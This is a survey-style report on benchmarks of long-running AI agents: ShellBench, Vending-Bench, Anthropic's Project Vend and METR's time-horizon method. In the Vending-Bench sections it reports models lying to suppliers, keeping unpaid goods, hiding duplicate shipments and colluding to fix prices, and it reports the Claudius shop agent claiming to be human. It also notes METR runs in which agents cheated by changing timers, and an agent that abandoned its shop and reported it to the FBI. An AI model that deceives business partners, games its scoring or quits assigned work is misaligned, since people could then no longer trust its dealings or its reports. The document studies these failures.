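### Repeating the same task in ShellBench

Someone who leaves an agent to work alone needs it to succeed every time, so an average success rate can be misleading. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or choosing a restaurant. The tasks were based on more than 10 million real requests. Each combination of model, harness and reasoning effort attempted each task three times, for 53,100 runs in total.

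GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra's result | Expected if every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one success in three | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| Three successes in three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Comparing the second and third columns shows that the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Astra succeeded every time on about half the tasks and failed every time on about a quarter, where retrying doesn't help much. Results on the remaining quarter varied between attempts, so one successful trial would give a user false confidence. MacAgentBench found a similar difference on Mac tasks, where the best system succeeded at least once in four attempts on 85.2 per cent of tasks and in all four on 58.6 per cent.

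ShellBench measures repeatability on short tasks. The median run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness, so its results don't measure how often an agent would repeat a success over thousands of steps.

Its scoring is also strict, because a run must meet every criterion to pass. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that supported its choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, mostly because the others left out some file names. In another task, 422 of 531 attempts left out something much more important to the user, a plan for collecting a child from school.

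GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Human reviewers checked a sample of its decisions and confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 failures, so the scores may be somewhat too low. Separately, the model graded 40 pieces of work repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail, so some of the variation between attempts may come from the grader.

### The model's share and the harness's share

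*The Horizon Gap*, by Chen and colleagues, left open how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from its harness. ShellBench also provides some of the best evidence on this question. Koc and colleagues used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among possible sources. For the 11 models tested in all five harnesses, the model accounted for 95.7 per cent of the variation and the harness for 0.36 per cent. The remaining 4 per cent came from particular pairings of model and harness and from chance.

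The 95.7 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of models. GPT-6 Luna passed 18.8 per cent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 per cent, a range wide enough to make any difference between harnesses look small. Among the five best models, the choice of model accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation and the harness for 16.5 per cent. The harness can change which of two leading models performs better. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 percentage points in a harness called Pi but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

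MacAgentBench seems to contradict these results. According to Help Net Security, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7 per cent of tasks in the OpenClaw harness, but only 39.2 per cent with just screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Much of that gap came from OpenClaw's ready-made instructions for common jobs. On tasks those instructions didn't cover, the harness lost its advantage, and most models did worse with it.

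MacAgentBench compares a well-equipped harness with a very basic one, while all five harnesses in ShellBench are well equipped. Together, the two tests suggest that a model needs good tools, but that on short tasks the choice among good harnesses usually matters less. Several of ShellBench's researchers work on OpenClaw, but their results hardly favour it. OpenClaw's average score was 45.23 per cent, compared with 45.22 for Pi.

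Neither test provides much evidence about summaries and external memory, which matter most when a run is too long for the model's context. HandsOffBench is more relevant. Its fuller harnesses raised the best score by seven percentage points, a worthwhile improvement, but more than 60 per cent of the subtasks remained incomplete.

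## Running a vending business in simulation and in an office

Running a shop, unlike moving an office, has no end point at which someone can check the finished work. The owner repeatedly orders stock, sets prices and pays rent, each time with whatever money and goods are left. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI-testing company Andon Labs, gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. They kept each task simple to measure long-run coherence, an agent's ability to keep working towards its goal, with an accurate picture of its situation, over a very long period.

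### How the simulated business works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It can search the web, exchange emails with suppliers, and check its bank balance and storeroom. A subagent, standing in for a human helper, stocks the machine, collects the cash and changes the prices. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

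The suppliers are real wholesalers with simulated replies. When the agent emails one, GPT-4o writes the answer, using what a web search finds about the company. The customers are an equation. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a base level of daily sales and an elasticity, E, which measures how strongly sales respond to price:

daily sales ≈ base sales × [1 + E × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price] × adjustments for the day, season, weather and variety of stock

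The program then adds random noise and limits sales to what is in the machine.

Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, base sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price to $2.20 cuts sales to 8.5 a day. If the drink costs $1 wholesale, daily profit rises from $10 to $10.20. But if the supplier charges $1.40, daily profit at the $2 price falls to $6. With figures like these, finding a cheap supplier matters far more than adjusting the shelf price.

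A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. It ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of the record, so it has a notepad and two databases for storing anything it needs later. Its score is its net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

One round of trade (finding a supplier, ordering, stocking the machine and collecting the money) takes perhaps half a dozen dependent actions. Each round determines the cash and goods available for the next, so the business is a long series of connected short plans. The main danger is that one failure stops all the later rounds. If the chance of such a failure is the same every week, it must be below about 1.3 per cent for the agent to have at least an even chance of lasting a year.

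Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218, but only three of its runs made money. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 and GPT-4o $335. One person with no prior knowledge of the task finished with $844 after five hours. This human baseline is weak because it comes from a single attempt that covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini got as far as day 222.

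### From a late delivery to the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days:

1. The agent ordered stock and assumed that it had arrived when it was still on its way. Agents in several runs made this mistake on the morning of the expected delivery date, when the goods could still arrive later that day.
2. It told the subagent to fill the machine. The subagent returned an error, because there was nothing to load.
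3. The agent treated the error as a system failure. It had also misread the rules, and expected the run to end after ten days without sales instead of ten days without paying the fee.
4. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, emailed imaginary executives and announced that the business was closed.
5. The $2 fee kept coming out of its account. The agent reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime.
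6. The harness kept prompting it to continue, and it refused, writing that "the business is dead".

The agent would have solved the original problem if it had checked the storeroom again that afternoon. Its mistake was even easier to undo than a wrong voltage in the tokamak, but the plasma controller received new measurements automatically, while the vending agent had to decide to look. It didn't, and kept reasoning from its first wrong conclusion.

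Other models failed in similar ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

### Failures and the full context window

The models lose their oldest messages once their context is full, but this does not appear to explain why their sales stop. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's context filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context was full after 51 days on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its context would have filled. When the researchers varied the context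 limit for GPT-4o mini, agents with more context did worse.

This is good evidence that agents don't fail simply because the record fills up, but it doesn't rule out memory loss as a cause. A supplier's address that drops out on day 51 may not be needed until day 80, so if lost information caused the failures, we would still expect a delay between the record filling up and the failure. A correlation between nine averages is also weak evidence about individual runs.

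The 18-day run is more convincing because it probably went wrong long before its record was full, so the agent still had the information it needed to correct its mistake. Even in its better runs, Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notepad every day and never read it back, a problem that a bigger notepad wouldn't solve.

### A year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lengthens the run to a simulated year, with 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now overcharge, send something other than what they promised, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens.

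Only the money in the bank counts at the end, so a sensible agent should also plan to run down its stock before the last day.

The table combines the September 2026 leaderboard and test results with two scores from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, a Chinese news report of 15 November 2026. Each score is an average of several runs, usually five or six.

| Model | Average final balance | Spread, where reported |
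|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | $16,484 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | $9,628 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |

Small differences in rank mean little. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by less than the spread in Astra's results, and the same is true of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7. The improvement over time is much larger than these gaps. Grok 4.3 finished its simulated year with an average of $35, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

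Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the models in the first test did less and less after about day 120. This is direct evidence that long-run coherence has improved. The best models also got low prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

*Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. The best model makes roughly a quarter of that. The estimate is calculated from earnings of $206 a day for 302 days, not measured by having a person run the machine.

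### What the final balance leaves out

An agent can't raise a money score through activity that only looks productive, which is a major advantage over awarding points for intermediate steps. But a money score combines everything the agent did into one number. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending operations at several sites, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

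In the first test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst score was $476, which is the starting money minus twelve daily fees. GPT-4o averaged $335 after selling 258 items per run. Scoring by money therefore ranked doing almost nothing above keeping a shop open at a loss, although keeping the shop open takes far more coherence.

Bargaining also affects the score a great deal, since a lower wholesale price raises the profit on every later sale. A model could therefore overtake another by writing better emails, without planning any further ahead. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for goods and ordered too little at a time to get wholesale discounts. The model had also recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible traps. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low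 score.

Some of the bargaining was dishonest. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35. The rival matched the false price. In another run, Claude multiplied its real costs by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

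In Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at one location, some models also fixed prices. Inc. Russia describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 a bottle and then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the management and asked for a penalty. Opus 5 also broke agreements, 11 of them over the series.

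The instructions partly encourage this conduct, because they tell the agent that only its final balance matters. The models also knew they were in a simulation, so their conduct may not predict what they would do with a real supplier. A high score evidently doesn't require deception, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned far more than Opus 5.5. Measuring how much lying adds to earnings would require comparing runs of the same model with and without it.

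### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs tried the same job in a real office. The Decoder reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop with a fridge and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, suppliers and prices, and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

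Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, but it lost money, and Anthropic wrote afterwards that "we would not hire Claudius". MarketNews' *Project Vend* reports that it gave customers details of a made-up payment account, sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, handed out discounts and failed to raise prices when demand was high. It also once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

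Few of these mistakes were failures to plan far ahead. Checking what a cube cost before quoting a price would have prevented the loss on it. The office was harder than the first simulation mainly because Anthropic's employees repeatedly asked for discounts for fun, while the simulation represented customers with an equation.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went better. Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They added a customer database, improved web search and stock tracking, and introduced a second agent as chief executive and a third to design merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

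No one can say exactly how much each change contributed, because the team kept altering the set-up and there was no clear boundary between the phases. MarketNews reports that fixed procedures and price checks helped more than pressure from the chief-executive agent. This is plausible, since a compulsory price check directly prevents sales below cost, while a second language model may be as easy to persuade as the first. But the newer models probably helped too. In Vending-Bench 2, where every model gets the same tools, Grok's average rose from $35 with version 4.3 to more than $10,000 with version 4.7.

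The Decoder reports that Claudius remained open to manipulation and made legal errors despite better procedures. At a machine in the Wall Street Journal's office, a staff member produced forged board papers that suspended the chief-executive agent's authority and all for-profit sales, and the business soon stopped running as intended.

Andon Labs has since given agents more to manage. In 2026 it gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a San Francisco shop with two human employees, mainly to find out what such an agent can't handle, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

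In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. By early December 2026, eight of those businesses, including a printer of funeral programmes, had made a total of 11 sales, and all eight had lost money. These are early figures, and the task is harder than Vending-Bench in that the agents have to find people who want what they sell. Vending-Bench supplies the machine, the location and a steady stream of customers.

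## Software and research projects measured by human working time

In 2025 METR proposed a common unit for measuring software and research tasks, the time a skilled person needs to complete them, and used it to define an AI system's time horizon. This unit makes it possible to compare a bug fix with a machine-learning experiment, which can't be done with a domain-specific score such as the bank balance of a vending business.

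### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person less than a minute and the longest about 30 hours. One eight-hour task, described in *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

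1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. An agent makes six independent runs at the task, up to a limit on tokens and time. It generally has the same instructions and tools as the people had.
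3. A program marks each run as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the human times at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent.

The curve has this form:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely. β measures how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

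Suppose a system has a time horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.7. A task of two and a half hours is a quarter as long, or two halvings, so the right side is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. That corresponds to a success rate of 80 per cent. The same calculation gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% |
| 2.5 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

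A system with a ten-hour time horizon might be 99 per cent reliable only on six-minute tasks. METR doesn't publish time horizons for 99 per cent success because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

β varies between systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50 per cent success and 20 minutes at 80 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The newer model could handle tasks about five times as long if half the attempts could fail, but hardly any longer if only a fifth could. (METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting between these two estimates, so the comparison is rough.)

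### What a ten-hour time horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the length of tasks in human working time, not how long an agent can work. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look things up less and often write a program in one go.

A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at ten-hour tasks may still succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. The figure would be about 60 per cent if runs were independent and depended only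 on a task's length. Repeated attempts at the everyday tasks in ShellBench also often give the same result.

The time horizon is much shorter when several runs in a row must succeed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is, on average, about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the usual time horizon. At that ratio, a ten-hour horizon would fall to just over four hours.

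METR also records times from people who don't know the project when they start. It compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and an employee who already knows the code may finish much sooner. In the office move, an outsider might need a day to work out which contracts to cancel, while the manager could do it in an hour. A ten-hour time horizon therefore represents less than ten hours of work for an experienced employee.

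METR requires a task to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

### From minutes to a working week

METR's first results, from March 2025, covered systems released since 2019 and showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 systems. The table shows five of them, followed by a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

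| System | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The choice of tasks considerably affected the estimates, so the doubling times are only rough. With the new task suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for systems released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty.

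Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. A test can set an upper limit on a system's ability only if it includes tasks the system fails. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the graph in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

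METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results on work relevant to AI research, and noted in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The Astra figure is best treated as approximate, because it is second-hand and earlier estimates for long tasks had very wide intervals.

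A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with three- to fourfold at the original pace. A post titled *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated tenfold annual growth after Time Horizon 1.1. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of companies' spending on computing. The November figure, if correct, does not yet show this slowdown.

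### Cheating and cost

A scoring program can mark a run as a success when the agent has cheated, for example by changing the timer when told to make a program faster. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR also removed or rewrote some tasks in January 2026 because they were easy to cheat on.

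METR checks that each agent has a large enough token budget, so a time horizon measures what an agent can do, not whether it is cheaper than a person. To compare costs, METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

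Six AI models then tried to improve an entry that people had already refined heavily, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The entry was hard to improve, and the test doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, but the results suggest that agents are best value on small budgets and fall behind people when progress requires many failed ideas. Two of the contest's most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

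### Training on answers a program can check

METR's tasks resemble those on which companies train their models. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl similarly found in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that advances in 2025 were greatest where answers were easy to verify, and that they came largely without bigger training runs.

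A common form of this training works as follows. The model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, and a set of tests passes two of them. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. The learner compares each attempt with that average:

advantage = score − average score of the group

The two successful attempts each have an advantage of 0.75, and the learner makes the choices in them more likely. The other six each have an advantage of −0.25, and the learner makes the choices in those less likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a company can repeat the process millions of times. In mathematics, the check may be a known answer or a proof-checking program.

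The training weakens when people disagree about what counts as success. Suppose a grader makes the wrong decision with probability e. A good attempt then passes with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the average difference between them is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

If the grader is wrong a quarter of the time, the difference is half what it would be with a perfect grader, and the model needs roughly four times as many attempts to detect it equally well. If the grader is wrong half the time, the model gets no useful information. Both results assume that the errors are random. A grader with a consistent bias, such as a preference for long and confident reports, will teach the model to write that way.

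Slow feedback also makes it hard to train models for long research projects. A software test may take a minute, but a new research direction may take a year to succeed or fail. A company would collect few results in that time, and each would depend on hundreds of decisions, which makes credit assignment difficult. Developers can train a model on software tasks much as AlphaGo was trained on Go, with a clear score and easy restarts, but they can't train it to choose research directions that way.

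Even in software, an automatic test may miss much of what people want. A program can pass its tests but be so badly organised that another programmer would have to rewrite it. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole rather than only by automatic scoring.

### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

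Reports of the first task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. A design might be competent enough to pass but still not be useful to researchers who have better ideas, though this is speculation. The reported scores suggest that models improved at this work over the year.

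Designing an evaluation requires foresight that many coding tasks don't. The designer has to anticipate how an agent might cheat, whether the scores will separate strong systems from weak ones, and how soon the test will become too easy. The answers may not be clear for months, when it is far too late to try another approach.

Philosophical arguments are harder to score because competent people disagree about them. A low score could mean that the model missed a flaw in the reasoning, or only that it disagreed with the human judges. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

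### Difficulty and human time

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. They also let the relationship between human time and difficulty curve to fit the data.

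One analysis found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The analysis's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, on all 12 measures used.

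This weakens the claim that equal distances on METR's graph represent equal progress. It matters less for the newest systems, because most of the improvement in prediction came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The re-analysis also doesn't challenge the exponential trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its time horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's graph after rescaling. But they warn that difficulty could level off again among longer tasks, and that METR's method would not detect it.

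The time people take on a task may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI systems in other kinds of work. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, it found little connection between how long people took and how often AI systems succeeded.

There is more doubt about the human times themselves. METR had no valid measurement for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five had measured times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Measuring more tasks takes a lot of work. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, even the incomplete set of times took several researcher-years.

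Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, but goes too far in concluding that the graph reveals almost nothing of substance. Errors in the human times distort the trend only if they are proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every time horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. The errors could well vary with task length, because METR relies most on estimates for the longest tasks. If those estimates alone were twice the true times, they could add a whole doubling to the newest systems' results, or about four months of apparent progress.

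Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent success doesn't amount to reliability. METR replies that the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar, so a stricter standard shortens the tasks that systems can complete without much changing how fast their length grows. That answers the objection as far as the rate of improvement is concerned, but a user who needs a correct result today still has to go by the shorter task length at 80 per cent.

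### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have started to publish results from their own work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these results to argue that METR's graph greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam also works out the task lengths that METR's trend would predict from the systems' scores on a broader index of AI ability, and finds them 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

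OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives these estimates of how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, the 50 per cent time horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve drawn through two points is crude, and the 80 per cent figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests how both sides could be right. The length of task that agents at OpenAI complete half the time may be growing nearly as fast as METR reports, while the length they can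 complete reliably has grown much more slowly.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis. It reports that agents still have trouble with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

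Some of Naam's gap comes from comparing different kinds of human time. He acknowledges that an expert in a field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people whose work METR times. If the tenfold difference applied, the gap would shrink to about three- or fourfold. His prediction for OpenAI also works out at nearly nine hours at 80 per cent success, whereas the longest 80 per cent time horizon METR had measured by early 2026 was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

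The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is not surprising. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and, in its study of research at Anthropic, similarly warns that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be very useful to someone who can correct its work. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power.

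### Planning, knowledge and trial and error

A system can achieve a long time horizon through knowledge as well as planning, so a long horizon is not direct evidence of long-range planning. A person who has never programmed a graphics chip may spend most of the eight-hour Python task reading manuals. A model that learned from thousands of similar programs can start writing at once, so it may need far fewer steps that depend on earlier ones.

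Trial and error can also replace planning. A run counts as a success in the time horizon even if the agent made mistakes and recovered from them. An agent that tries twenty repairs and tests each one may succeed without predicting what any of them would do, and a faster agent can try more repairs before its time runs out. This works in METR's tests because very few of the tasks penalize mistakes, as Witkin points out, citing METR's own description. It would work badly for an action that the agent could take only once, such as giving notice on a lease.

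Toby Ord observed in 2025 that agents' success rates in METR's results fell with task length roughly as if each minute of human work carried the same risk of failure. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps. Later analyses found that success on long tasks falls more slowly than the formula predicts, and in 2026 Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as it works through a task.

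Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks carry a constant risk of failure that gives an agent a 50% chance of lasting 40 hours, and the other half carry a constant risk that gives it a 50% chance of lasting one hour. The second column below gives the average success rate for this mixture. The third gives the success rate if all tasks carried the same constant risk and the one-hour result were unchanged.

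| Task length | Easy and hard tasks mixed | One constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 74% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 61% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 44% | 9% |

The agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. It seems to become steadier the longer it works in the second column because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. Where half of all runs succeed, two runs at the same task would both succeed 25 per cent of the time if all the tasks were equally hard, and 50 per cent of the time if the agent could always do half of them and never the rest. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task of length t equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length

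2^(1/k) × t

where k is above 1 if the risk of failure rises during a task, and below 1 if it falls. For five leading systems in METR's original data, the estimates of k were above 1, the opposite of a declining risk. With Time Horizon 1.1, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

A k above 1 could mean that agents get worse as they work, but Zhao points out that it could also mean that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. Separating the two explanations would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. HandsOffBench comes closer to such a test, finding that agents do worse on a subtask inside a complete project than on the same subtask alone.

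## Self-models in robots and language models

METR's curve lets an outsider estimate how often an agent will finish a task of a given length. An agent would need a self-model to make the same estimate about itself. It might then turn down tasks it would probably fail, or ask for help before spending any money.

### Body, behaviour and abilities

Researchers use the word "self-model" for predictors of three different things:

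- **The body.** A robot uses a body model to predict where its arm will end up after a motor command.
- **Future behaviour.** The office manager who sets a reminder about the lease is predicting that, without it, the lease will slip the manager's mind.
- **Abilities.** The manager who hires an electrician is predicting that a do-it-yourself job would fail.

A system can have any one of these without the others. For example, a factory robot arm may have an accurate model of its body but no estimate of how often it drops objects.

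None of these self-models implies consciousness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes predicting one's own outputs from introspection, which would involve some awareness of how one is processing information. Even an accurate self-description is weak evidence of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model trained to have a certain preference may report it correctly without monitoring its own decisions, because training also stored a fact about the preference.

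### Robots that learn their own bodies

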